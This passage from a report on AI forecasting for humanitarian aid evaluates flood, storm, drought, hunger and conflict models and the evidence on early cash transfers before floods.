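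National services know their own dams, embankments and gauges. Bangladesh's 300-metre model mapped the July 2020 Jamuna flood better at short lead times than two global systems did. The global systems were more useful near the border because they also cover the river upstream in India. National services now have less need to choose between the two approaches, because Google released the code for its river model in June 2026 and they can retrain it on their own data. *The next chapter in flood resilience* (Nearing and Cohen, 2026) reports that the Czech service found the Google model's forecasts comparable to those of locally calibrated models.

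### Google's river model since 2024

Google originally based its case for Flood Hub on a 2024 paper in *Nature*, *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*. Most rivers in poor countries lack the long record of measurements needed to calibrate a model, but the paper found that an LSTM trained on other rivers could predict floods five days ahead about as reliably as GloFAS estimated them on the day, or better.

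Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *When are AI models ready for deployment?*, rescored the same model under stricter rules. Google had counted a hit when the forecast and the real river each crossed their own flood threshold within two days of each other. Li and colleagues required the forecast to cross the threshold taken from real measurements, on the same day as the river. Hydrologists set these thresholds by return period, so a ten-year flood is one that the river reaches or exceeds once in ten years on average. Across 5,065 gauged basins, the model caught fewer than 6% of ten-year floods under the stricter rules, and only 7% of its alarms for them were right. GloFAS also scored much lower under these rules.

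The two changes don't matter equally for relief. Insisting on the measured threshold is harsh, because a model that always puts a river 20% too low can still give good warnings if forecasters lower the alarm level to match. How much timing matters depends on the use. A flood that arrives a day later than forecast is tolerable for an agency moving cash five days ahead, but not for a family deciding whether to sleep at home tonight. The hardest objection to answer concerns rare floods. The *Nature* paper covered nothing rarer than ten-year events, and for 100-year floods Li and colleagues found that only about 1% of alarms were right.

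Flood Hub has since moved to a second version. Its developers trained it on 15,923 gauges, up from 5,680, and gave it GraphCast's rain forecasts. Cohen and colleagues tested it on the years 2016 to 2023, each time withholding the test year and its neighbours from training. They used the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency,

NSE = 1 − Σ(observed − forecast)² / Σ(observed − average)²,

which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than the river's long-term average. At gauges that the model had trained on, the median was 0.83 on the day and 0.64 seven days ahead. At sites it had never trained on, the seven-day figure was 0.48, against 0.37 for version 1. Both versions scored higher than GloFAS.

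Google describes this as six extra days of reliable forecast on gauged rivers and one extra day elsewhere. The six-day figure means that version 2's six-day forecast was not measurably worse than version 1's same-day estimate. The one-day gain is more relevant to much relief work, which often takes place along rivers without gauges.

NSE covers every day of the year, and most days have no flood, so a high score doesn't guarantee good flood warnings. In the public comments on *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (2026), the referee Dai Yamazaki noted that the paper had no counts of missed floods or false alarms, and that the smoother forecasts could underestimate peaks. Some of the improvement may also come from rivers that had a gauge only in the second training set.

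Google added flash floods to its flood forecasts in March 2026. Flash floods follow heavy rain within hours and often strike far from any gauge, so the company used its Gemini model to extract past floods from news reports and trained an LSTM on them. The service gives up to 24 hours' notice for squares of 20 by 20 km, in places with more than 100 people per square kilometre. *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* (Zlydenko and Cohen, 2026) estimates that the US weather service catches 22% of flash floods and that 44% of its alarms are right. It finds that Google's model does about as well by the same measure in many countries that flood often. The share of correct alarms is probably higher than estimated for both, since some real floods never make the news. Much of Africa has too few recorded floods to test the model there.

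### AIFL and the problem of rare floods

AIFL is a useful case because its developers published its hits and false alarms alongside its general scores. In *AIFL*, Taccari, Tazi and colleagues (2026) first trained the model on 18,588 river basins with reconstructed weather from 1980 to 2019. They then retrained it on 2,010 of those basins with the forecasts ECMWF issued from 2016 to 2019, which contain errors that reconstructed weather does not. They tested it on 2,003 basins from January 2021 to September 2024. The model had already trained on these rivers, so the test does not measure how well it forecasts rivers without gauges.

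AIFL's median score was 0.66 on a version of the Kling–Gupta efficiency, which combines errors in timing, average flow and variability. GloFAS has a reported score of 0.70, but for other stations and with reconstructed weather, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. At 1,218 shared stations, AIFL scored 0.64 and the first version of Google's model scored 0.68. AIFL did better on most small rivers and Google's model on most large ones. These AIFL scores all use one-day weather forecasts. With weather forecasts made more than five days ahead, AIFL's median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency fell below zero, which means that for at least half of the stations, the river's long-term average flow would have been a better guess.

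The flood counts are much weaker. Taccari and colleagues counted in two ways, and both required the forecast to match the exact day of the flood.

| Flood size | Caught, using the model's own threshold | Alarms that were false | Caught, using the measured threshold | Alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-year | 39% | 15% | 50% | 58% |
| 5-year | 14% | 14% | 35% | 63% |
| 10-year | 0% | 0% | 25% | 71% |

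With its own thresholds, AIFL gave no false alarms for ten-year floods, but it also detected none of those floods. A system that never raised an alarm would get the same result. ECMWF's *AIFL* (2026), a summary for the general public, claims zero false alarms for all flood sizes, but the table in the paper contradicts this.

Single successes also need careful interpretation. During Storm Henk in January 2024, the flood model AIFL forecast a flood at Straimont in Belgium six days before the peak. The run of 27 December missed it because that day's weather forecast put too little rain over the catchment. The flood was about a five-year event by the station's measurements, but would have counted as a 20-year event by the model's own thresholds.

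Other models also perform worse on rarer floods. *Hapi* (2026) reports F1 scores for RiverMamba, a research model designed for floods, across the United States in 2024. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both precision and recall are high. For forecasts made four days ahead, RiverMamba scored 0.58 on 1.5-year floods, 0.15 on 20-year floods and 0.05 on 100-year floods.

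Physical models may still have an edge in forecasting rare floods. *RiverFormer* (Ozer, Papp and colleagues, 2026) compared several systems at 1,033 gauges in November. Its transformer model was about level with the first version of Google's model on everyday flow and scored best on common floods, but GloFAS, a physical model, did better on 20-year floods. That result rests on only 92 flood days and on a GloFAS reconstruction of past flows instead of real forecasts. Because 738 of the gauges were in North America, the study also can't settle which system an agency in Mozambique should use.

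### Storms

A cyclone's path depends mostly on winds across thousands of kilometres, which an AI weather model represents well even on a coarse grid. In the 2025 Atlantic season, Google DeepMind's cyclone model predicted tracks more accurately on average than the main American physical model, GFS. A cyclone's strength depends on a core that may be only tens of kilometres wide, which a 28 km grid blurs. The same grid also blurs local rainfall.

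A more accurate forecast of a storm's track helps relief agencies mainly by narrowing the list of districts that should prepare. It doesn't give the height of the storm surge in a particular bay, which also depends on the tide, the shape of the seabed and the angle at which the storm arrives. Agencies should check the accuracy of a model's track, wind and rain forecasts separately, because a model can be the best available on one and mediocre on another.

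### Drought and El Niño

Seasonal forecasts estimate whether a whole season will be wetter or drier than usual, because nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day three months ahead. They rely on influences that change slowly, mainly ocean temperatures. They usually give the probability that the season's rainfall will be in the range of the driest third of past years. With no information about the coming season, that probability is 33%.

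Even a forecast whose probabilities are exactly right may be only slightly better than one that gives the same probability every year. In an invented example, ten of 30 seasons are dry. The forecast gives a 50% chance of a dry season in ten of the seasons, and five of those turn out dry. It gives 25% in the other 20, and five of those turn out dry. Forecasters score such probabilities with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the season was dry and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. This forecast scores 0.208, about 6% better than the 0.222 for a flat 33% every year. An agency that acted on every 50% forecast would have acted before five of the ten dry seasons, and unnecessarily five times.

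AI has less data to learn from for seasonal forecasts than for river forecasts. Good satellite records go back about 45 years, so any one place has about 45 examples of each season. Developers can add thousands of simulated years from climate models, but the network also learns those models' faults.

El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every few years, is the strongest of the slow influences. It tends to bring drought to southern Africa and heavy October-to-December rain to parts of East Africa. Forecasts of an El Niño in 2026 therefore gave agencies reason to prepare for opposite hazards in the two regions months ahead. But they did not predict conditions in any one district, and the regional pattern does not always hold. In 1997–98, during one of the strongest El Niños on record, much of southern Africa escaped the severe drought that forecasters had warned of.

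### Why a good river forecast can be wrong for a village

Jamira is an island in Bangladesh's Jamuna River. In 2025, according to Rest of World's *AI Forecasts Unlock Aid for Farmers Before Floods Strike*, farmers there delayed planting because they expected the usual summer flood, which didn't come. Some planted in early September, and unusually heavy rain then drowned their crops. A river forecast could have been accurate all summer without predicting the rain that destroyed the crops.

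Such a gap can have other causes. Global models predict the average flow over a day, so they can miss a short peak on a small river. A dam operator may open the gates, which no weather forecast shows. An embankment may protect one bank and push water onto the other, and a village half a metre above its neighbour may stay dry. The same depth of water also does far more harm a week before the harvest than a week after.

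A local gauge shows whether the river is rising and lets forecasters correct a model that always predicts too high or too low. GiveDirectly, an NGO that plans to send cash ahead of floods in Bangladesh, intends to check Flood Hub against the national gauges for this reason. Where there is no gauge, a painted pole can partly replace it. Farmers along the Teesta River use a pole with green, yellow and red lines to judge the danger.

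Residents know which path floods first and how high the water is on a marked pole when it does. They can also report flooding from rain or a broken embankment, which a river gauge may miss. Their accounts of old floods are less reliable, because people forget dates and remember the worst years best.

Flood-extent maps show where the water went, and are most useful for correcting the next forecast. Radar satellites can detect water through cloud, and the EU's monitoring service uses them worldwide. DLR's *GFM (Version 2)* describes a new version of the service, due in March 2027, that adds an AI method for detecting water. Such maps often miss shallow water, flooded crops and streets between buildings, and a satellite may pass over only after the flood has peaked.

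### Testing a forecast before relying on it

A published global score is a reason to test a system, but it can't replace a test where the agency works. The agency should first define the event in local terms, such as water over the school road, and the lead time it needs. It then needs old forecasts at exactly that lead time. Google has released past forecasts for over a million places, and GloFAS has its own archive. Simulations that use observed weather will overstate the system's forecast accuracy, as will tests on years that the model trained on.

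Suppose a district flooded in six of the last 20 years, and forecasts made five days ahead predicted four of the floods, missed two and gave three false alarms. Recall, the share of floods that were predicted, is 4 in 6, or 67%. Precision, the share of flood warnings that were correct, is 4 in 7, or 57%. With so few floods, the true recall could plausibly lie anywhere between about 22% and 96%. Pooling data from similar districts narrows that range, though neighbouring districts that flood in the same storm add less evidence than districts that flood independently.

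The forecast also has to do better than the calendar alone. An agency that acted every August would catch all six floods but act needlessly 14 times, a precision of 30%. The forecast nearly doubles that precision but misses two floods. Which is better depends on how serious a missed flood is compared with a wasted action, and that judgment is part of setting the trigger. General scores need the same comparison. If the season alone explains 70% of the variation in a monsoon river's flow, a table of daily averages gets an NSE of 0.7, so a model that scores 0.64 there would be less accurate than the table.

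The Mali Red Cross triggers early action from water levels measured upstream, which gives at most four days' notice. *Assessing the riverine flood forecast skill of GloFAS and Google Flood Hub* (Kuipers, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) compared that trigger with the two global systems, using river measurements and reports of flood damage. Both systems were good enough beyond four days in areas that flood often, and they covered more of the country, so the study suggests that plans could work with seven days' notice. The researchers caution that the quality of the damage records limits the test, because a correct alarm is counted as false if nobody reported the flood.

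An agency has to repeat the test whenever the system changes. *A decision-led evaluation approach for flood forecasting system developments* compared two versions of GloFAS in Bangladesh over the years 1999 to 2018. The newer version was better at detecting small and medium floods on the Ganges, but the older one did better on the Brahmaputra.

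## Forecasting hunger, conflict and displacement

Groups of analysts grade the hunger in a district from surveys, market prices and harvest reports, and most hunger models are built to predict that grade. Forecasters can check a flood model against a river gauge, but no instrument measures hunger across a district.

### How analysts grade and project hunger

Most countries with recurring food crises use the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC). West Africa's Cadre Harmonisé has the same five phases.

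| Phase | Name | What it means for a household |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimal | Meets its food and other basic needs without unusual measures |
| 2 | Stressed | Eats just enough but cannot afford some other essentials |
| 3 | Crisis | Goes short of food, or avoids this only by selling things it needs to earn a living |
| 4 | Emergency | Has large food gaps and high malnutrition, or is selling its last means of living |
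| 5 | Catastrophe; famine if a whole area meets the criteria | Has almost no food, whatever it tries |

Analysts usually assign an area the highest phase that at least 20% of its people have reached or passed. If 12% are in Phase 3 and 9% in Phase 4, the area is in Phase 3, because 21% are in Phase 3 or worse. If that total were 19%, the area would be in Phase 2. Famine has stricter criteria. At least 20% of households must face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of young children must be acutely malnourished, and hunger, alone or with disease, must kill at least two people in 10,000 every day. In a town of 100,000, that is at least 20 deaths a day, which means many people have already died by the time analysts can confirm a famine.

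IPC analysts from governments, UN agencies and NGOs review the evidence together until they agree on a current phase and a projection for the coming months. The process uses data but is still mostly a qualitative judgment based on local knowledge, according to the University of Illinois' *How machine learning can improve food insecurity predictions*.

The US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) uses a compatible scale, but its own analysts build scenarios for the next eight months. *AI can boost, not replace, early warning systems that predict hunger crises* (Button, 2026) describes their method. The analysts define the area and period, describe current conditions, and state their assumptions about rain, prices, wages and fighting. They then work out how households' food and income will change, and what phase the area will reach as a result. Finally, they list events that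 would change the projection, such as a failed rainy season. FEWS NET projected that 115 to 125 million people in the countries where it works would need food aid in December 2026.

### What goes into a hunger model

A model's developers choose its inputs, target and lead time. *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* (Machefer, Ronco and colleagues, 2026) uses monthly data on districts and provinces in 80 countries from 2007 to 2024. The inputs include rainfall, soil moisture, plant growth, food prices, conflict events, displacement and population. The researchers average the weather over a year and give more weight to recent weeks and the growing season, since rain outside that season does little for crops. The main target is whether an area will be in Phase 3 or worse, and the lead times are three, six and nine months.

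Phone surveys supply some of the most current inputs. Interviewers ask what a household ate over the past seven days and combine the answers into a Food Consumption Score, which reflects the variety, frequency and nutritional value of the food. Families without a phone are missing from such surveys, and they tend to be poorer. *Real-time small area estimation of food security in Zimbabwe* (2025) therefore used a face-to-face survey from 2023 to correct later phone interviews, and kept the 2024 face-to-face survey aside as a test. (Records of how people use their phones are a different source and predict food security poorly.)

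WFP's HungerMap Live is the best-known public system. When it started in January 2020, its models mainly estimated how many people were currently eating too little in places with no recent survey. WFP had trained them on 14 years of data from 63 countries. The version it released in April 2026 adds forecasts for 16 of the worst-affected countries, with modelling support from Google.

The Center for Global Development's *The Coming Humanitarian Data Drought*, co-written by the head of WFP's food security analysis, reports that WFP can forecast food consumption 30 days ahead with 95% accuracy. The paper does not define accuracy, and a month is a short lead time for this indicator. In Nigeria and Chad, WFP publishes food consumption as an average over 90 days of interviews, so two-thirds of the interviews behind next month's figure have already taken place. If 40% of households ate too little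 in the earlier months and 55% do in the next, the published figure rises only to 45%, and a forecast that repeated today's 40% would be five points off.

In 2026, WFP staff used HungerMap Live to identify urgent need in Burhakaba, a Somali district 180 km north-west of Mogadishu. They then gave food to 48,000 people there and nutrition support to 3,000 women and children, according to allAfrica's *In Somalia, AI Is Helping Deliver Food to Hungry Families* (2026). Simon Renk, who heads WFP's analysis in Somalia, said the agency knew of the danger before children's malnutrition worsened. This shows that staff use the tool, but they might have identified Burhakaba without it, since IPC analysts had already projected a famine there in 2022. WFP could reach only one in ten Somalis in need, and Renk said better evidence for setting priorities "doesn't make the shortage of support acceptable".

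MERIAM, a model by the NGO Action Against Hunger and the University of Maryland, predicts how many children in a community will be malnourished, and how severely, up to six months ahead. It uses data on health, nutrition, weather, harvests and conflict. A health worker can measure a child's arm or weight, which gives malnutrition an advantage over IPC phases as a forecasting target. In 3BL Media's *East Africa Knows El Niño Is Coming. Will We Act in Time?*, Rotimy Djossaya of Action Against Hunger writes that MERIAM covers just two counties in Kenya. Djossaya gives no error rates and says the forecast "is not a breakthrough" unless it leads to action.

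### Two tests from 2026

Machefer and colleagues published the broadest test in November 2026. They trained their models on past data, tested them on the following four months, then moved both periods forward and repeated the process. Their main measure, PR-AUC, is roughly a model's average precision as its cut-off is lowered to catch more crises. A perfect model scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about the base rate.

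Three months ahead, the best model scored 0.87 against IPC grades and 0.84 against FEWS NET's, counting only areas whose status had changed at some point. Results were about as good at six and nine months. National scores varied widely, mostly with how often a crisis was recorded. In Afghanistan the pooled score was 0.96 against IPC grades and 0.40 against FEWS NET's, but a model with no predictive skill would have scored 0.91 and 0.29, because the two sets of grades cover different years and record crises at different rates. In Nigeria the score against IPC grades was only 0.43, despite more than 11,000 test observations.

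The models were also compared with persistence, a forecast that repeats the last known phase. One of the two leading models did not beat it significantly across all areas graded by FEWS NET. Where models did better on the Brier score, some of the gain came from forecasting probabilities instead of a yes or no. Suppose an area's status stays the same 85% of the time. Persistence gives a yes or no, is wrong 15% of the time and scores 0.15. A forecaster who repeats the same phase but gives it a probability of 85% scores 0.1275, which is better, without knowing anything more about the area. Machefer and colleagues acknowledge this advantage.

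The models failed to predict two other targets, whether an area would reach Phase 4 and whether it would deteriorate into crisis. Fewer than 5% of cases were positive in half the test periods, and the researchers left both targets out of the rest of the study.

They also compared the factors that help the model predict crises with those that appear to cause them. High food prices were the strongest predictor but had no detectable effect of their own on the chance of a crisis three months later. Surges in conflict events were weak predictors but raised that chance by about 2 to 5 percentage points, depending on the data source. An agency that treats a model's "top drivers" as a list of things to fix could easily spend money on the wrong ones. The causal estimates are only moderately robust, since unmeasured factors could explain some of the effects.

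*Filling survey gaps in food security monitoring* (Kopp, Ishida and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models estimate current hunger in places without a survey. The researchers used weekly data for Nigeria and Chad from October 2022 to December 2023 and hid whole regions from the models. Each model estimated the share of households eating too little and gave a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The table compares the researchers' Gaussian process model, which explicitly links nearby places and dates, with XGBoost, the decision-tree method that WFP uses for HungerMap.

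| Country and model | Average error (percentage points) | How often the 95% range held the true value | Average width of the range (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, Gaussian process | 4.2 | 99% | 34 |
| Nigeria, XGBoost | 5.0 | 25% | 4 |
| Chad, Gaussian process | 4.7 | 97% | 29 |
| Chad, XGBoost | 5.3 | 19% | 3 |

The average errors are similar, but XGBoost's ranges are far too narrow. Kopp and colleagues calculated those ranges themselves, so any that WFP uses internally may be better. The wider ranges reflect the uncertainty more accurately but are hard to use. An estimate of 20% to 54% for a Nigerian state hardly helps an agency decide whether to go there first.

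Other published figures are harder to interpret. CGIAR's *As famine data dries up, can AI step in?* gives a hit rate of 94.1% for a model from the food policy institute IFPRI that forecasts up to a year ahead. A hit rate ignores false alarms, so a model that predicted a crisis in every district would score 100%. PreventionWeb reports "46% higher accuracy" than existing systems for a model that reads news from 37 countries, which means little without knowing how accurate those systems are. Pedersen (2026), in *CERES*, is more candid about a 90-day forecasting system for 43 countries. The system gave its top alert in four past emergencies, but Pedersen calls these results sanity checks and is archiving new forecasts so that others can check them later.

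### Why new crises are the hardest to predict

Hunger changes slowly. A family that has sold its animals is still poor six months later, and roads closed by war usually stay closed. A persistence forecast, which assumes that hunger will stay at its current level, is therefore right most of the time, but it can never predict a new crisis.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 districts, 300 are in crisis. Six months later, 290 of those 300 are still in crisis and ten have recovered, while 40 of the other 700 have fallen into crisis. Like a persistence forecast, a model predicts that all of the first 300 will stay in crisis, but it also predicts new crises. It correctly predicts 60% of the 40 new crises and raises false alarms in 10% of the 660 districts that stay out of crisis.

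| | Persistence | Model that looks for new crises |
|---|---|---|
| Districts classed correctly | 950 (95%) | 908 (91%) |
| F1 score for being in crisis | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| New crises found, out of 40 | 0 | 24 |
| False alarms, out of 660 | 0 | 66 |

The model that finds 24 new crises scores worse on both general measures than the persistence forecast, which finds none. Only 24 of the model's 90 warnings of new crises (27%) are correct. To match persistence on accuracy while still finding those 24, it would have to cut its false alarm rate from 10% to below 4%.

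Rare events also give a model few examples to learn from, and their causes differ. Dave English, a data engineer at FEWS NET, asks how a global model would have handled the invasion of Ukraine, when major wheat and fertiliser exporters stopped shipping and prices soared. Aid added to an existing crisis can still save many lives, but early warning is most valuable where nobody is yet preparing, so a buyer should ask for a model's results on new crises alone.

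### Conflict and displacement

Researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo run VIEWS, which forecasts deaths in fighting that involves a state. It gives monthly figures up to three years ahead, by country and, in Africa and the Middle East, for squares about 55 km across. The monitoring group ACLED runs CAST, which forecasts the number of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians over the next six months, by country and province. A battle that kills 200 people counts as 200 deaths in VIEWS but as one event in CAST. Ten roadside bombs that kill nobody add no deaths to VIEWS and ten events to CAST, and a logistics team planning a convoy may care more about them than about the battle.

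Past violence is the best predictor of future violence, so both systems are most useful where a war is already under way. A peaceful province has no recent violence to base a forecast on, and the decision to attack may rest with a few commanders who hide it. The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call this the hard problem of conflict prediction, and found that the topics in news reports give some warning where there has been no recent fighting. Signals can also come late. In the hunger model of Machefer and colleagues, the weight of conflict in the forecasts for Palestine jumped by 79% in October 2023, the month the war in Gaza began, which was too late to warn of the war.

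Displacement models depend partly on conflict forecasts and share their weaknesses. Foresight, from the Danish Refugee Council, uses indicators of a country's economy, government, security and environment to forecast the total number of people displaced from it one to three years ahead. A forecast of totals can also look accurate if it just repeats the latest figure. If three million people are displaced this year and 3.15 million next year, repeating this year's number gives an error of under 5%, but it gives aid agencies no warning that they will need tents for another 150,000 people.

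UNHCR's Project Jetson, an experiment that began in 2017, made more local forecasts, predicting monthly arrivals in each region of Somalia. Displaced people told UNHCR staff that families sell their goats before leaving because the animals would not survive the journey, so the team added goat prices to data on rain, rivers and violence. A drop in goat prices can therefore signal displacement, but prices also fall when a Gulf state bans livestock imports. Development Initiatives' *How can AI be used to improve predictions of humanitarian need?* also points out that need may itself drive the conflict and displacement that modellers use to predict it.

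### When the surveys stop

FEWS NET went offline in January 2025, when the United States froze foreign aid, and came back in June. It missed two of that year's three regular assessment rounds, according to the World Bank's *Global food security monitoring goes dark*. In February 2025, the US government also ended its funding for the Demographic and Health Surveys, which had measured children's height and weight, among other things, in about 90 countries since 1984. The Gates Foundation later paid to finish some of the surveys already under way.

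According to *Statement From Dr. Rajiv J. Shah* (2026), FEWS NET stopped reporting on Afghanistan, Somalia and Yemen in August 2026, though 38.1 million people there were expected to face crisis-level hunger or worse. In NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system* (2026), Jeremy Konyndyk, a former US aid official, suspected that the government did not want its own system to document the damage from its aid cuts. The State Department replied that coverage had always varied with need, policy priorities, access and cost, and promised that reporting would resume in September.

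WFP also collected less data in 2025. It carried out 800,000 interviews, down from 1.1 million in 2024, and 18 of its offices monitored hunger in real time, down from 35 in 2022. During a famine in Sudan, fewer than half the planned child malnutrition surveys took place. In the March 2026 round of the Cadre Harmonisé, only two of 18 countries could contribute newly collected data. The World Bank estimates that about 13% of people in crisis-affected areas, or 44 million, live in countries without usable data.

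Agencies understandably cut spending first in places they consider stable, but new crises start in such places. A model can keep producing estimates for the whole map after the interviews stop, so users may not notice the missing data. Some evidence suggests that models can bridge a gap. In tests by Machefer and colleagues, models that tolerate missing data lost at most seven points on any measure when they worked without the previous grade. But the researchers could measure that loss only because later grades existed. WFP's surveys and other data collection cost about $30 million a year, less than 0.1% of the UN's appeal for 2027.

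### Disputed grades and prevented famines

A model trained on IPC phases learns to predict a committee's decisions, including the committee's habits and oversights. Governments may resist the word famine because it can scare off investors, and some control where survey teams may go. Researchers at Tufts University interviewed analysis teams in South Sudan, Somalia, Nigeria and Yemen, who blamed gaps in the data largely on insecurity, missing political authorisation and lack of money. If a region is in Phase 5 (famine) but officials keep it classified as Phase 4, a model that predicts Phase 4 will be scored as correct. If analysts consult a model's map before they set the phase, comparing the model's prediction with that phase may not be an independent test.

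Successful aid also makes forecasts harder to assess, because it can prevent the outcome they predicted. In September 2022 IPC analysts projected famine in Baidoa and Burhakaba for the last three months of the year. Aid increased sharply and the famine did not occur, although a later study estimated that the drought caused about 43,000 deaths across Somalia in 2022. The projection would count as a false alarm, but it may have correctly described what would have happened without the extra food. allAfrica's *WFP Global Outlook* reports a similar claim by WFP for 2025, that its work had pulled communities in Haiti, Sudan and South Sudan back from Phase 5.

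Models trained on such cases can underestimate hunger when aid stops. If past droughts ended in Phase 3 because food arrived, a model without data on aid learns that droughts of that size lead to Phase 3. The inputs listed by Machefer and colleagues include no measure of aid, and their data end in 2024, before the steepest cuts. Konyndyk told NPR that WFP used to feed about two million Somalis a month with US help and now feeds 350,000, on half rations. Forecasters can limit the problem by publishing two projections, one with the planned aid and one without. FEWS NET already marks on its maps the areas that would be at least one phase worse without aid.

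### How much to leave to the model

In *Responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (*Nature Food*, 2026), Weston Anderson of the University of Maryland and 14 co-authors recommend AI forecasting where data are plentiful, such as in climate and satellite monitoring. For prices, livelihoods and conflict, where data are irregular, they would use AI to collect and organise information and have an analyst review every forecast before release. One reason is that armed groups sometimes falsify information, according to WorldPop's *Experts call for “human-in-the-loop” AI to safeguard global food security*. The researchers also want independent auditors to accredit models.

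FEWS NET's attempt to count cattle by satellite shows what an analyst can add. The satellite passed at noon, when the cattle were under the trees, so the images showed none. An automated system could have reported that the herds had gone.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues in *AI and Global Food Security* that AI should be used more widely because it can process more data more often, combine systems that now work separately, and find early signals in local news. Its examples include a WFP pilot that forecast food consumption over 60 days in four countries, and a malnutrition model that the University of California, Berkeley built with Kenya's drought authority. In *Using AI to Fight World Hunger*, Swanson, Curtis and colleagues (2026) go further and describe AI that starts pre-approved aid instantly in a crisis.

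Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Google's charitable arm paid for the second CSIS piece, and Google supports HungerMap's modelling. Several of the *Nature Food* authors work for FEWS NET, which AI might replace. But the group also includes Machefer and Michele Meroni, who built the 80-country model, so a wish to protect analysts' jobs doesn't fully explain the group's position.

CSIS also wants local experts to check the data and the results, so the two sides differ mainly on whether a forecast may release aid before a person has reviewed it. For hunger, the cautious side has the better argument. Food crises usually build over months, so a week of review does little harm, and the models are weakest on new crises, where a knowledgeable analyst can help most. The case for automation is stronger for a flood expected in three days.

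### Warnings that nobody acted on

CSIS concedes that even a perfect forecast may not overcome politics, lack of money or blocked access. Somalia in 2011 is the standard example. FEWS NET and the UN's food security unit for Somalia began warning of a crisis in August 2010, after forecasts of poor rains, and kept warning as two rainy seasons failed. Large-scale funding came only after the UN declared a famine on 20 July 2011. About 258,000 people died between October 2010 and April 2012, roughly half of them children under five.

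Seal and Bailey, in *Famine in Somalia and the Failure of Data-Driven Humanitarianism*, draw lessons from the failure to act on available information. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of southern Somalia and had banned WFP and other agencies. US counter-terrorism law made aid groups fear prosecution if any food reached al-Shabaab, and American aid to the area had already fallen steeply. A more accurate model would not have removed any of these obstacles. The main donors also had not agreed in advance to pay once a forecast reached a certain level, so each new warning led only to more discussion.

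## What people gain when cash arrives early

Anticipatory action is meant to prevent delays like the one in Somalia in 2011. Agencies agree in advance on a trigger, actions and money, in a plan they call a framework. In 2025 agencies activated frameworks 146 times in 54 countries and released almost $120 million, according to *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026), a summary of the yearly count by Anticipation Hub, where agencies share experience of acting early. The number of active frameworks grew from 154 to 262 in a year, most of them for floods, droughts and tropical storms.

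Funding has not kept pace with the number of activations. Agencies released $198 million for 98 activations in 2023, or about $2 million each, according to Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action in 2024*. In 2025 they released $120 million, an average of about $0.8 million per activation. The 2025 total was 0.6% of all humanitarian funding that year, which Devex's *How humanitarian funding collapsed in 2025* puts at $20.5 billion. Divided among 9.6 million people, it comes to $12.50 each. But the counts include people who received only a warning, according to Anticipation Hub's *Notes for Tables A1 A2 and A3*, so those who received cash or goods were fewer and got more than that on average.

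### Early cash compared with what?

A study that compares early cash with no cash mostly measures how much cash helps a poor family in a bad month. An agency with a fixed budget has to choose between paying early and paying later, and only a study that includes a group paid later can directly inform that choice. The main flood and drought studies differ in whether they include such a group.

| Shock | Early payment per household | Comparison | How households came to be in each group |
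|---|---|---|---|
| Flood, Nepal, 2022 | $115, from two days after the peak | Same sum about six weeks after the peak | At random, by village |
| Flood, Bangladesh, 2024 | $41, from two days before the peak | Same sum one or two months after the peak | At random, by village |
| Flood, Bangladesh, 2020 | About two weeks' food spending, on average a week before the local peak | No cash | By whether they had a working account with one mobile-money firm |
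| Flood, north-east Nigeria, 2022 | About $400, when the trigger was crossed | Same sum after the flood | At random, by household |
| Drought, Niger, from 2021 | Large transfers before the lean season | Aid at the traditional time | At random |
| Drought, Somalia | $210 at once | $70 a month for three months, also early | At random, by household |

### The trial in Bangladesh and Nepal

Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Action for Floods*, ran the strongest of these studies with WFP, in 138 Nepali and 300 Bangladeshi villages. Every listed household was due one payment, and the villages that received it early were randomly selected. The payment covered 80% of a month's minimum food costs in Nepal and 39% in Bangladesh.

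In Nepal the river peaked on 9 October 2022 and the first early payments went out on 11 October. About 46% of the early group had the money within three days of the peak and over 90% within two weeks. The late group received it in late November. In Bangladesh the early payments began on 4 July 2024, two days before the peak. A second group received the money in early August and a third on 6 September.

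Interviewers visited three times: when only the early group had money, after the late group had been paid, and a final time in May 2023 in Nepal and September 2024 in Bangladesh. The table shows how many points higher the early group scored than the late group (in Bangladesh, the one paid in August) on the Food Consumption Score, which runs from 0 to 112. The late group averaged about 47 at the first visit.

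| | First survey | Second survey | Final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal | +2.9 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Bangladesh | +0.5 | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| Both, weighted by precision | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.4 |

The combined first-round gain of 1.1 points, or 2.4%, is borderline. If early cash made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. Bangladesh's own gain on this score could easily be chance. The score gives four points for each day in the week on which a household eats meat, fish or eggs. Early cash added about a quarter of a day per week, or roughly one more day per month, which accounts for nearly all of the combined gain.

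Other measures also improved. An index of how often families skip meals, borrow food or stretch their supplies in other ways fell by 6.8%, and the share of households with an acceptable diet rose by 4.2 percentage points. Symptoms of anxiety and depression fell by 0.10 standard deviations, and life satisfaction rose by 0.18. In Bangladesh, early recipients saved $3 more and borrowed $9 less than families still waiting for their money.

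Once both groups had their money, these differences largely disappeared. Christian and colleagues nevertheless count the early gain as a net benefit. At the second survey, the late group had only caught up, although it had been paid more recently and should have been ahead if early payment had merely moved the benefit forward. A comparison with the third group in Bangladesh, which had received nothing, supports this reading. In August, six weeks after payment, the early group still scored 2.2 points higher than that group.

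The argument is weaker for Nepal. Interviewers returned there about six weeks after the late payment, so the late group may have eaten better in December without any survey recording it. In Bangladesh, interviewers returned after two weeks, so they were less likely to miss a gain.

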